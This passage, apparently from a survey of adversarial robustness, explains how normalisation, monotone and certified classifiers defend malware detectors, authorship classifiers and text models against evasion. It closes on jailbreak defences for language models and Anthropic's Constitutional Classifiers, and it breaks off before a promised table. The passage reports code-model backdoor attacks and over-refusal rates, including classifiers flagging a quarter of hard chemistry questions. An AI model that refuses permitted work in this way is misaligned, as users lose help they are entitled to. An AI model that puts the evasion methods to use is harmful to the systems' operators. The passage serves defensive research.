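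The neural network lost almost two thirds of its F1 because all its weights had to be non-negative. Constraining only its last layer lowered F1 to 17.5% and stopped no attacks by the fully informed attacker, since added features could still lower the layer's inputs. For this constraint to work, those inputs must never fall when the attacker adds features. Fleshman and colleagues had suggested that it would be enough for the last layer's inputs and weights to be non-negative.

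MalSets meets this condition without constraining the earlier layers. A text model turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small network $\varphi$ turns this list into 200 values. For an app with the set of features $S$, MalSets takes the maximum of each value over all features and adds up the results with non-negative weights:

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \varphi_j(s), \qquad \text{score}(S) = b + \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S), \quad w_j \ge 0.$$

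If the attacker adds a set of features $T$, each maximum becomes the larger of $r_j(S)$ and $r_j(T)$, so neither the maxima nor the score can fall. The text model also lets MalSets use feature names that did not appear in the training data. These made up 85% of the distinct names in the test period.

Herzog and colleagues also give figures that seem to count conflicts, although their wording is loose. Apparently, 32% of malicious apps shared all their features with some harmless app when the detector saw only 10,000 features, compared with 14% at 100,000 features and 3% with all of them. Adding features can only reduce such conflicts, because a harmless app must then contain more of the malicious app's features to cause one.

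On this reading, the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy in the dataset is small. A classifier could avoid all conflicts by misclassifying every conflicting malicious app. With a tenth of apps malicious, these make up at most about 3% of all apps when 10,000 features are used and 0.3% when all features are used, so the best robust classifier need not misclassify more harmless apps than that. Conflicts in 3% of malware can hardly explain the drop in F1 from 48.1% to 38.4%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from learning, although a larger sample would probably contain more conflicts.

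Retraining can also help a model without a monotone constraint. When attacked apps entered the monthly training data, the success rate of attacks on the ordinary model with all features fell from 96.5% to 24.5%. The model's F1 was 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%, but it was only 30.3% when the attackers also tried to keep their apps from being selected for labelling.

### Guarantees for one class

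Monotonicity protects against unlimited additions. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) instead uses convexity to protect a single "sensitive" class, such as malware, against size-limited changes in either direction. The classifier computes features $\varphi(x)$ and outputs "sensitive" if $g(\varphi(x)) > 0$, where $g$ is convex, so its graph never lies below any of its tangents. The features must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant $K$, changing the input by a distance $d$ changes the features by at most $Kd$.

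Their theorem gives a radius within which the answer cannot change. Let $x$ be an input that the classifier calls sensitive, and let $v$ be a nonzero slope of $g$ at $\varphi(x)$, or more exactly a subgradient, which also covers points where $g$ has a corner. The classifier then calls $x + \delta$ sensitive for every change $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_p < \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{K\,\|v\|_{p,*}}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_{p,*}$ is the dual norm, which limits how much a change of a given size can affect a weighted sum. The dual of the l2 norm is the l2 norm itself, and the dual of the l-infinity norm is the sum of absolute values. The proof follows from the tangent:

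$$g(\varphi(x+\delta)) \;\ge\; g(\varphi(x)) + v \cdot \big(\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\big) \;\ge\; g(\varphi(x)) - K\,\|v\|_{p,*}\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

The right-hand side is positive if $\delta$ is within the radius.

For example, let the input be a single number, with $\varphi(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^2 - 1$. The classifier labels numbers below $-1$ or above $1$ sensitive. At $x = 3$, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the guaranteed radius is $8/6 \approx 1.33$. The true distance to the boundary is 2, so the guarantee is correct but smaller than it could be. The tangent gives only a lower limit on $g$, so the same argument cannot protect inputs that the classifier labels non-sensitive.

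The guarantee takes little time to compute, but it requires the classifier's non-sensitive region to be convex in feature space, meaning that the region contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that such a classifier can still perfectly fit the CIFAR-10 training images of cats and dogs, though the proof doesn't cover its accuracy on new images. In tests on malware and three image datasets, they report guaranteed radii competitive with those of the best existing methods.

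Moving the decision threshold trades performance on one class for performance on the other. A classifier that labels every input sensitive has an unlimited guaranteed radius for the sensitive class but mislabels every input from the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare methods at thresholds where clean accuracy is the same for both classes.

### Applicants who withhold or misreport data

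People who apply for a loan or a university place may also choose what a classifier sees. Their aim differs from a malware author's because all applicants want to be accepted, whether or not they are qualified. To be correct, the classifier must accept at least one of the reports that a qualified applicant can submit and reject every report that an unqualified applicant can submit.

Suppose a university makes test scores optional. Of its applicants, 30% have a high score and are all qualified, 30% have a low score and are all unqualified, and 40% never took the test. Three fifths of those who never took it are qualified. If everyone who took the test reported their score, accepting all but the low scorers would be right for 84% of applicants. But low scorers can withhold their scores, and the same rule would then accept everyone and be right for only 54%. Accepting only high scorers is right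 for 76%, the best possible result, because the university can't distinguish a low scorer who withholds the score from someone who never took the test.

The rule that accepts only high scorers is truthful, meaning no applicant can gain by withholding or changing data. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) characterises all truthful classifiers for applicants who can withhold data and develops three methods for this setting, MINCUT, HC and IC-LR. On real datasets, these methods did better than standard ones that ignore applicants' incentives. They assume truthful training data, which may be hard to obtain if earlier applicants also withheld information.

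Restricting the search to truthful classifiers loses nothing if the reporting relation is transitive. Take any classifier $f$ and define

$$f'(x) = \text{accept} \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f(z) = \text{accept for some } z \in N(x).$$

If applicants are honest, $f'$ accepts exactly those who could be accepted by $f$ by choosing their best report. $f'$ is also truthful, meaning that no applicant can gain by misreporting. Suppose $x$ can report $w$ and $f'$ accepts $w$. Then $w$ can report some $z$ that $f$ accepts, and by transitivity $x$ can report $z$ too, so $f'$ accepts $x$. Withholding data is transitive because leaving out one item and then another is the same as leaving out both.

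Without transitivity, a truthful classifier can be much worse. Suppose loan applicants can overstate their income by up to 5,000 euros, and the lender wants to accept everyone who earns at least 40,000. The lender can require a reported income of 45,000. Everyone who earns at least 40,000 can then qualify, exaggerating if necessary, and nobody else can. A truthful rule cannot achieve this. If it accepts a reported income of 40,000, it must also accept 35,000, since people with that income would otherwise gain by reporting 40,000. It must then accept 30,000 for the same reason, and so on down to zero.

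## Normalising inputs before classifying them

If a defender converts every for-loop to a while-loop before classifying a program, an attacker gains nothing by making the same change. Security engineers have used this kind of normalisation since the early 2000s, when they began converting network traffic to a standard form before checking it for intrusions. Wang and colleagues turned it into normalise-and-predict, a defence for trained classifiers.

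### One representative for each group

The attack relation is transitive because the attacker can chain edits, but it need not be symmetric because some edits can't be reversed. Two inputs belong to the same group if the attacker can turn each into the other. Every input belongs to exactly one group, and some groups have only one member.

The defender picks a fixed representative for each group. Let $r(x)$ be the representative of the group that contains $x$. The defender replaces every training example $(x, y)$ with $(r(x), y)$ and trains a classifier $f$ by any ordinary method. After training, the defender classifies each new input $x$ as $f(r(x))$.

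If a manipulation stays within a group, the classifier receives exactly the same input as before, so its answer can't change. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the procedure, including how the defender chooses representatives. It also holds if training went badly, whereas the robustness of an adversarially trained model depends on how well training worked.

Larger groups protect against more manipulations but discard more information.

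### Why merging reversible changes preserves robust accuracy

A normalised classifier has to assign the same class to every input in a group. Wang and colleagues prove that this restriction does not lower the highest possible robust accuracy.

Theorem. If $R$ is reflexive and transitive, some classifier of the form $f(r(x))$ has the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can reach.

Proof. Let $f$ be a classifier with the highest robust accuracy, and let $f'(x) = f(r(x))$. Suppose $f$ protects an input $x$ with label $y$, and the attacker turns $x$ into $z$. The attacker could also turn $z$ into $r(z)$, since both are in the same group. By transitivity, $r(z)$ is in the reachable set of $x$, so $f'(z) = f(r(z)) = y$. This holds for every $z$ that $x$ can become, so $f'$ protects $x$ too.

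Wang and colleagues' proof changes the classifier's answer one input at a time, but it also relies on the fact that an attacker who can reach one member of a group can reach all of them.

The theorem covers only robust accuracy. If the attacker also has edits that work in only one direction, normalisation can lower clean accuracy more than necessary. Suppose a program by Ann and a program by Ben differ only in their loops, so the attacker can turn either into the other. The attacker can also turn both into a program by Carla, but can't change Carla's program. Ann's and Ben's programs each make up 10% of all inputs, and Carla's makes up the other 80%. The highest possible robust accuracy is 0.8, which a classifier reaches by labelling Carla's program correctly. Without normalisation, this classifier can still label all three unaltered programs correctly. With normalisation, it must give Ann's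 and Ben's programs the same label, so its clean accuracy falls to 0.9 while its robust accuracy stays at 0.8.

If every edit is reversible, normalisation causes no such extra loss, because even the best robust classifier must give every input in a group the same answer. The formula for equivalence classes then gives the exact loss of clean accuracy.

### Changes that work in one direction

In an earlier version of this work, *Robust Learning against Logical Adversaries*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) merged more inputs. They gave two inputs the same representative whenever a chain of edits connected them, regardless of each edit's direction. This makes the classifier robust everywhere but can make it less accurate. In the earlier example with $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$, merging all three inputs lowers the highest robust accuracy from 0.98 to 0.49 if their labels all differ.

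The proof above only requires that the attacker can turn each input into its representative, so such merging can lower the highest robust accuracy only when the attacker can't do this. If $x$ can become $z$ but $z$ can't become $x$, the defender can merge the two and use $z$ as the representative without lowering the highest robust accuracy, although clean accuracy may fall. In the three-input example, no choice of representative works, because the attacker can't change $z_1$ or $z_2$.

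This kind of merging would work especially badly for adding unused calls to a program, because it would put all programs into a single group.

The published version therefore merges only inputs that the attacker can turn into each other, and uses adversarial training against the remaining edits. The defender normalises each training example, searches for the worst version that the remaining edits can produce, and trains on that version. Normalising first makes the search much smaller. For example, a program with 20 calls, each with three interchangeable versions, has $3^{20}$ variants, or about 3.5 billion, and normalisation reduces them to one.

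### How hard the attacker's search can be

Adversarial training requires finding the worst input in the reachable set, which Wang and colleagues prove is PSPACE-hard in general. The corresponding search for small pixel changes is NP-hard. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most experts believe its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

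The proof uses a standard problem from hardware and software verification, which is to decide whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. We describe each state by a string of $d$ zeros and ones, treat each possible step of the system as an edit, and set the loss to 1 for forbidden states and 0 for the rest. The highest loss in the reachable set is then 1 exactly when the system can reach a forbidden state. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete, so finding the worst manipulation is at least as hard.

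The problem is difficult partly because the attacker may need a very long chain of edits. If the only edit adds 1 to a 50-digit binary number, getting from all zeros to all ones takes more than $10^{15}$ edits.

The theorem describes the worst case over all possible relations, so it doesn't show that the search is this hard for loops or function calls. Finding exact representatives can also be hard in general, but Wang and colleagues show that for reversible edits it is no harder than finding the strongest attack. All members of a group have the same reachable set, so for a given model and label they have the same worst manipulation, which the defender could use as the representative.

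### When normalisation makes learning easier

Normalisation can also reduce the learning cost, because a simpler model may be enough. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that sees five features. Suppose they are the calls $a$, $a'$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, where $a$ and $a'$ are interchangeable. A program is malicious if it contains one of these combinations:

- $b$ and $c$
- $b$ and at least one version of $a$
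- $c$, $d$ and at least one version of $a$

A linear detector adds up the weights of the calls in a program and answers "malicious" if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. No such detector can be right about every program. A program with $a'$ and $b$ is malicious and one with $b$ and $d$ is harmless, so

$$w_{a'} + w_b > t > w_b + w_d, \quad\text{and hence}\quad w_{a'} > w_d.$$

But a program with $a$, $c$ and $d$ is malicious and one with $a$, $a'$ and $c$ is harmless, so

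$$w_a + w_c + w_d > t > w_a + w_{a'} + w_c, \quad\text{and hence}\quad w_{a'} < w_d.$$

The two requirements contradict each other because a linear detector counts $a$ and $a'$ separately when a program contains both. If the defender replaces them with a single feature that records whether either is present, a linear detector can classify every program correctly, using weights of 0.4 for this feature, 0.7 for $b$, 0.5 for $c$ and 0.2 for $d$, and a threshold of 1.

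### Rewriting programs step by step

Wang and colleagues built a source-code normaliser that doesn't need to list the members of a group. It counts 16 features of a program and applies edits that lower the total until no such edit remains. The table shows five of these features.

| Feature counted | Edit that lowers the count |
|---|---|
| For-loops | Turn a for-loop into a while-loop |
| C-style input and output, such as `printf` | Use the C++ equivalent, such as `cout` |
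| Boolean values | Replace `true` and `false` with 1 and 0 |
| User-defined names for types | Use the original type |
| Unused variables and functions | Delete them |

Suppose a program contains one for-loop and one `printf`, so its total is 2. An attacker replaces `printf` with `cout`, the for-loop with a while-loop and a 0 with `false`. The manipulated program has a total of 1, because only the `false` counts. The normaliser makes two edits to the original program and one to the manipulated program, and both end up with a while-loop, `cout` and 0. Each edit lowers the total by 1 and the total can't fall below zero, so the procedure always ends.

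The result is only an approximate representative, since two programs from the same group may end up in different forms. Some edits on the list also go in one direction only, such as deleting unused functions. These edits do not by themselves reduce the best robust accuracy, because the attacker can still turn every program into its normalised form.

### Identifying the authors of programs

Wang and colleagues tested the normaliser on 1,632 C++ files from Google Code Jam, a programming competition. The files come from 204 programmers who all solved the same eight problems. A classifier was trained on each programmer's solutions to seven problems, then tested on identifying who wrote each solution to the eighth. The results are averages over the eight possible choices of test problem.

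The attack, which Quiring and colleagues published in 2019, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries random sequences of edits and spends more time on those that look promising. It can make 42 kinds of edit, and the normaliser covers 35 of them. Wang and colleagues ran the attack with three attackers. The first doesn't know about the normaliser. The second is adaptive, meaning it knows about the normaliser and chooses each edit based on the model's output after normalisation. The third is also adaptive and may use all 42 kinds of edit. They tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a recurrent network, which reads its input in sequence. All figures are accuracies in percent.

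| Model | Clean | Attacker unaware of normaliser | Adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker, all 42 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, undefended | 88.4 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 0.9 |
| Recurrent network, adversarial training | 76.7 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Recurrent network, normalised | 78.7 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 49.9 |
| Random forest, undefended | 90.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| Random forest, normalised | 76.1 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 37.3 |

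Normalisation lowered clean accuracy by 9.7 points for the network and 14.3 points for the random forest, but raised accuracy under the adaptive attack by 50 and 57 points. With an exact normaliser, an attacker limited to the 35 covered edits could not have changed any answer, so accuracy under attack would have equalled clean accuracy. The gaps of 7.5 and 5.6 points between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack therefore measure how often the approximate normaliser fails.

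Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more than normalisation did and gave much less robustness. However, Wang and colleagues had to weaken the attack used in training to finish within a month on a 72-core server, so the comparison doesn't show what adversarial training could achieve with unlimited computing power. They cut the maximum length of the attack's edit sequences from 25 to 5 and the number of random trials at each step from 50 to 10. The trained network was correct about 60% of the time against this weaker attack, but only 30.8% of the time against the full one. Ordinary training took less than 12 hours, and normalisation added less than 12 more.

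Clean accuracy fell because the attacker controls features that help to identify authors. Suppose two programmers each wrote half of the programs, and one uses for-loops in 90% of their programs while the other does so in 10%. Variable names indicate the right programmer 80% of the time, independently of the loops. The most accurate classifier uses the loops and is right 90% of the time, but an attacker who rewrites loops can make it wrong every time. Normalisation leaves only the names, so the classifier is right 80% of the time, whether or not anyone rewrites the loops.

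In this example, the loss of 10 points is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues also call the loss in their experiment inevitable, but the accuracies alone can't establish that. Their loss is unavoidable only to the extent that different authors' programs fall into the same group. Some of it may be due to limited training data, since a model with seven examples per author may need obvious habits such as loop style, even if subtler features would be enough with more examples.

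### Detecting malware

The other experiment used Sleipnir, a collection of Windows programs, each described by which of 22,761 calls it contains. Wang and colleagues took 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless programs from it. The attacker could add calls or replace them with equivalent ones.

The normaliser replaces each group of equivalent calls with a single feature that records whether the program uses any of them. Two calls count as equivalent if they have the same name but come from different libraries, as with `memcpy`, or if their names differ only by an `Ex` ending for an extended version, an `A` or `W` ending for different character formats, or an `_s` ending for a more secure version. About 500 of the groups have more than two members, and the largest has 23.

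The defence first normalises substitutions, then uses adversarial training to handle additions, because additions can't be undone. The table compares it with three other detectors. An attack counted as successful if any of three attack algorithms got the program past the detector.

| Detector | Harmless programs flagged | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
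| Undefended | 10.0% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Adversarial training against additions | 10.7% | 6.4% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial training against both changes | 12.1% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Normalisation and adversarial training | 11.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% |

Most of the attacks that beat adversarial training against both changes came from an algorithm that searches for the best combination of calls within each group. The algorithm was too slow to use during training. Normalisation is guaranteed to defeat this search, because every combination within a group gives the same feature. The protection against additions is not guaranteed and may fail against a better attack. A monotone detector on the normalised features would be guaranteed to resist both changes, because neither can remove a feature.

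The normalised detector raises more false alarms than the undefended one, but it also misses less malware. If half of the programs are malicious, its clean accuracy is 91.55%, compared with 91.90% for the undefended detector. The loss is larger when malware is rarer, reaching almost 1.9 points if 99% of programs are harmless. Normalisation isn't necessarily the cause, since a detector adversarially trained against both changes without normalisation flagged slightly more harmless programs.

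The loss is much smaller than in the authorship experiment, probably because the choice between equivalent calls is only weakly related to whether a program is malicious. But the choice between equivalent ways of writing a loop is part of the style that identifies a programmer.

Sometimes the differences between equivalent versions of a program help to identify malware. Wang and colleagues imagine that the makers of zip tools agree to include a secret pattern that doesn't affect what the program does but distinguishes their tools from ransomware with the same features. A detector that recognises the pattern is more accurate until ransomware authors learn to copy it. Normalisation removes the pattern, so the detector never gains this accuracy.

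### Incomplete and incorrect lists

Normalisation gives no guarantee against edits missing from the defender's list. In the authorship experiment, the seven missing edits lowered the normalised network's accuracy from 71.2% to 49.9%, and the attack used these edits most of the time. Wang and colleagues left them out on purpose. One replaces a call to a function with the function's code, which can break other files that use the function. Others rename variables and functions to match another author's habits. Normalising names would remove much of the evidence about who wrote a program, and an attacker who has studied the other author's code may know that author's style better than the defender does.

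A list can also treat inputs as equivalent when the attacker can't turn one into the other. Suppose there are only two programs, one malicious and one harmless, that are equally common and that no attack can change. A detector can classify both correctly, but if the defender treats them as equivalent, the detector's clean and robust accuracy both fall to 0.5. Some edits in the authorship normaliser only approximately preserve a program's behaviour. For example, replacing the number type `float` with the more precise `double` can change how a program rounds its results.

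*Same Same But Different* (2025) addresses the same choice in detecting plagiarised programs. Its normaliser, Nocte, undoes common ways of restructuring copied code. To avoid false accusations, it uses only edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so it offers no defence against plagiarists who alter the behaviour. Plagiarists may also evade detection by restructuring code in ways Nocte doesn't undo. The edits are designed for Java, and according to the paper, other languages will probably need their own.

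Normalisation is also a weaker defence against attacks on training data when it misses the attacker's edits. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) studies attackers who plant examples with a particular coding pattern in the training data, so that the trained model misbehaves whenever that pattern appears in its input. Imposing a fixed style on all the training code had very limited success against this attack. According to the paper, this defence should give partial protection if the imposed style overlaps with the attacker's pattern.

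Longer lists may not keep up with attackers who find new edits automatically. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), AI agents search existing software for ways of rewriting code and apply them to other programs. The rewriting is meant as a defence against other AI agents that scan code for weaknesses without permission. Those agents found the extracted edits much harder to identify and undo than fixed ones such as loop unrolling, which writes out a loop's repetitions one after another. The paper tests that the rewritten programs still work, but doesn't prove that they always behave like the originals. A defender who added such edits to a normaliser might therefore merge programs that behave differently.

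Adversarial training still needs a source of valid edits, though it doesn't need a representative for each group. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes training on automatically disguised malicious code as the main emerging defence for language models that work with code. It warns that poorly chosen examples can make a model worse on ordinary code or leave it unprotected against new attacks, and calls for tools that produce many different edits and can prove them correct.

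## Word swaps, typos and reworded prompts

A small change to a text usually preserves its meaning, but many small changes in a row can reverse it. Suppose a classifier sorts six equally common one-word film reviews into favourable ("great", "good", "decent") and unfavourable ("mediocre", "poor", "bad"). The attacker may replace a word once with a neighbour in this list, which is a shorter version of the row of ten inputs. A classifier that labels every word correctly has a clean accuracy of 1 and protects four of the six words, all except "decent" and "mediocre", and no classifier protects more.

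Now suppose the defender groups words that the attacker can swap, as in the normalisation of programs. "Great" joins "good", "good" joins "decent", and so on, until all six words are in one group. The classifier then gives every review the same answer, which is right for only half of them, with or without an attack. Grouping has therefore lowered robust accuracy from 2/3 to 1/2 and clean accuracy from 1 to 1/2.

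The same thing happens with a real vocabulary. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each of 50,000 words a list of up to eight near-synonyms. They found that merging all connected words would put 19,122 of them in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words have no near-synonyms on their lists, so only about 6,500 words would be in groups of a useful size.

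### Fixed lists of substitutes

Jia and colleagues therefore forbid chains of swaps. The attacker may replace every word in a text, but each replacement must come from the original word's list, and no word may change twice. An earlier attack drew up new lists after every swap, which let the meaning drift. Even without chains, the median IMDB film review has $10^{31}$ allowed versions.

No computer can check that many versions one by one, so Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, the method records the lowest and highest value among the original word and its substitutes, then calculates lower and upper limits on every later value, layer by layer. If the correct answer still scores highest in the worst case within those limits, no allowed combination of swaps can change the network's answer.

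These ranges can be wider than necessary. If two interchangeable words have the values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the sum is 1 for both, but the ranges allow anything from 0 to 2. Training has to keep the ranges narrow as well as get the answers right, so it minimises

$$(1 - \kappa)\,L + \kappa\,U,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $U$ is the highest loss that the ranges allow, and $\kappa$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

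Jia and colleagues tested the method on IMDB reviews and on SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the networks for which they report clean accuracy. The attack column gives accuracy against a search algorithm, and the last column gives the share of texts with a proof, so robust accuracy lies between the two.

| Task | Training | Clean | Under attack | Proven |
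|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | Certified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI | Certified | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The defence lowered clean accuracy by eight points on IMDB and four on SNLI. Conflicts between reviews can hardly explain the loss on IMDB. Swaps never change the number of words, so two reviews conflict only if they have the same length and their words at every position share a substitute. Reviews can be hundreds of words long, so two with different labels will almost never match this way.

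The certified IMDB network also classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a smaller share than the ordinary network got right on new reviews. Making it deeper or wider did not help, though Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter ranges might. The low training accuracy points to a difficulty in learning. Part of that difficulty probably comes from the method of proof, because a network has to give up some accurate solutions whose ranges happen to be wide.

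The method also restricts the choice of network. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this by making random word swaps in a text, classifying many of the resulting versions and deriving a statistical guarantee from the votes. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with large pre-trained models such as BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu report better certified results than earlier methods on IMDB and Amazon reviews.

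### Clusters of words that share typos

Typos create conflicts between words with unrelated meanings. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let the attacker make one typo in every word of a sentence. The attacker can insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two adjacent letters, but can't change the word's first or last letter. Even "The movie was miserable" has more than 400 million allowed versions.

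Jones and colleagues' defence normalises each word separately. A fixed table assigns 100,000 frequent words to clusters, and a typo goes to the cluster of the most frequent word it could have come from. The classifier receives the most frequent word in each word's cluster instead of the word itself. Jones and colleagues trained BERT on these encoded sentences in the ordinary way, using the same table for every task. Most sentences have only a few possible encodings, even counting all their misspelt versions, so a computer can try each one and calculate robust accuracy exactly.

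They compared two ways of forming clusters. The first links any two words that share a typo, then puts all the words joined by a chain of links (a connected component) into one cluster. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "aboet", so all three words end up in one cluster even though "at" and "about" share no typo.

The second method balances two quantities. Stability is high if a word and its typos end up in few clusters, and fidelity is high if the encoding still distinguishes the common words:

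$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\, n(w), \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\, \|v_w - \mu_{c(w)}\|^2.$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$, and $n(w)$ is the number of clusters in which $w$ and its typos can end up. The vector $v_w$ has a 1 in the position for $w$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu_{c(w)}$ is the average of these vectors over the word's cluster, weighted by frequency. Putting two words with frequencies $p$ and $q$ in one cluster lowers fidelity by

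$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

If one word is much rarer than the other, this is about twice the rarer word's frequency. The penalty is therefore small for adding a rare word to a cluster and large for merging two common words.

The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union most improves $\gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$. Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on a separate set of film reviews. For example, a text might consist of 60% "at", 39.9% "about" and 0.1% "abet".

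| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words together | -1.000 | -0.481 | -0.8442 |
| "At" alone, "about" with "abet" | -1.001 | -0.002 | -0.7013 |
| Each word alone | -1.002 | 0 | -0.7014 |

The best choice is to cut the chain at the rare word. An attacker can still turn "abet" into something that the table assigns to "at", but this affects only one word in a thousand.

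The next table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent, on six tasks. SST-2 consists of film reviews. In MRPC and QQP, the model judges whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it judges whether one text follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Task | BERT, clean | Connected components | Balanced clusters |
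|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 80.6 / 80.1 | 83.1 / 80.7 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 83.8 / 80.9 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 84.2 / 82.2 | 85.0 / 81.4 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 65.7 / 61.4 | 69.1 / 62.8 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 73.3 / 70.5 | 76.6 / 71.9 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 52.7 / 46.6 | 59.2 / 49.8 |
| Average | 86.2 | 72.7 / 70.0 | 76.1 / 71.3 |

Connected components lower clean accuracy by 13.5 points on average, and balanced clusters by 10.1. Balanced clusters are also more robust on every task except QQP, so the extra merging in connected components usually doesn't improve robustness. Connected components would have equal clean and robust accuracy if the table covered every word, but an attacker can still turn a missing word into something the table covers. On RTE, both methods do slightly worse under attack than random guessing.

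Without a defence, even a limited attack reduced BERT's average accuracy to 6.6%. An automatic typo corrector reduced clean accuracy less than the clusters did, leaving it at 78.2%, but the same attack lowered accuracy to 35.3%.

Most of the accuracy lost to the clusters is probably avoidable. Two sentences conflict only if typos can make them identical word for word, and a reader can usually tell from context which word the writer meant. The table doesn't use that context. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect typo corrector would preserve more information and be at least as stable, but existing correctors make too many mistakes.

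### Scrambled letters

Jones and colleagues also tested an attacker who may freely reorder the letters between a word's first and last. For long words, this allows far more versions than a single typo does. "Perturbation" has 907,200 such reorderings but fewer than 600 versions with one typo. Unlike typos, however, reorderings are symmetric and transitive, so they group words into equivalence classes. Each class has an obvious representative, which consists of the first letter, the middle letters in alphabetical order and the last letter.

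Clean and robust accuracy were equal on all six tasks, as the lemma on such attacks implies. Both averaged 81.4%, only 4.8 points below BERT's clean accuracy. The defence did not reduce clean accuracy on MRPC, but reduced it by 0.6 points on SST-2 and almost ten on RTE.

Even this loss may be avoidable. "Form" and "from" belong to the same class, but the formula for lost accuracy applies to whole sentences, and few pairs of real sentences differ only in such words and also have different labels. The loss is more probably due to BERT having to process sentences that sometimes contain the wrong member of a class.

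### Early defences for language models

Language models such as ChatGPT are supposed to refuse certain harmful requests however the user words them. The attacker may rewrite the whole prompt, so no list of substitutes or typos covers every possible attack. With a defence in place, the model may also refuse harmless requests or give worse answers to them.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) measured how much several simple defences reduced the performance of the small open models of the time on ordinary prompts. One defence had ChatGPT paraphrase every prompt before the model received it. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model, performance fell by about 10% for two models and 15% for a third. ChatGPT occasionally answered the prompt instead of paraphrasing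 it, so the model received an answer in place of the user's request.

Paraphrasing resembles normalisation, but it offers no guarantee because two prompts with the same meaning can produce different paraphrases, and even the same prompt can be paraphrased differently on two occasions.

Jain and colleagues tested another defence that randomly splits some tokens, the words or parts of words that language models process, into smaller ones, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". They also tried training a model to refuse harmful prompts, which made up a fifth of the training examples. The table gives the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the models won.

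| Defence | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting tokens | Vicuna | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Splitting tokens | Guanaco | 53.2% | 48.9% |
| Refusals included from the start | Alpaca | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Refusals added in further training | Alpaca | 48.5% | 47.4% |

Training only on harmful prompts and refusals soon produces a model that refuses everything. This model is robust on every prompt because its response is always a refusal, like the detector that gives every file the same label. A stricter version of the mixed training, which also penalised harmful answers, made models repeat the same word in reply to almost any prompt.

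Jain and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects prompts containing improbable strings of words. It flagged about 6% of harmless prompts when it scored each prompt as a whole and about 9% when it scored short passages separately. They considered such a rate untenable for a system that drops every flagged prompt.

### Refusals by Anthropic's classifiers

Later systems leave the language model largely as it is and add separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Language models generate the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. These examples are also translated and paraphrased so that the classifiers learn to recognise many wordings.

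The first prototype refused about 44% of conversations on Claude's website. A later version with the same constitution refused 1.74% and let fewer attacks through in an automated test, although the attackers had designed those attacks for the prototype. Robustness therefore did not require refusing nearly half of all conversations, and most of the prototype's refusals came from its training and settings.

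Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They expanded the list of harmless topics, used more training data and adjusted the thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. Running them increased compute use by 23.7%.

Chemists fare much worse than this average. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

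The successor system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three predecessors. The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

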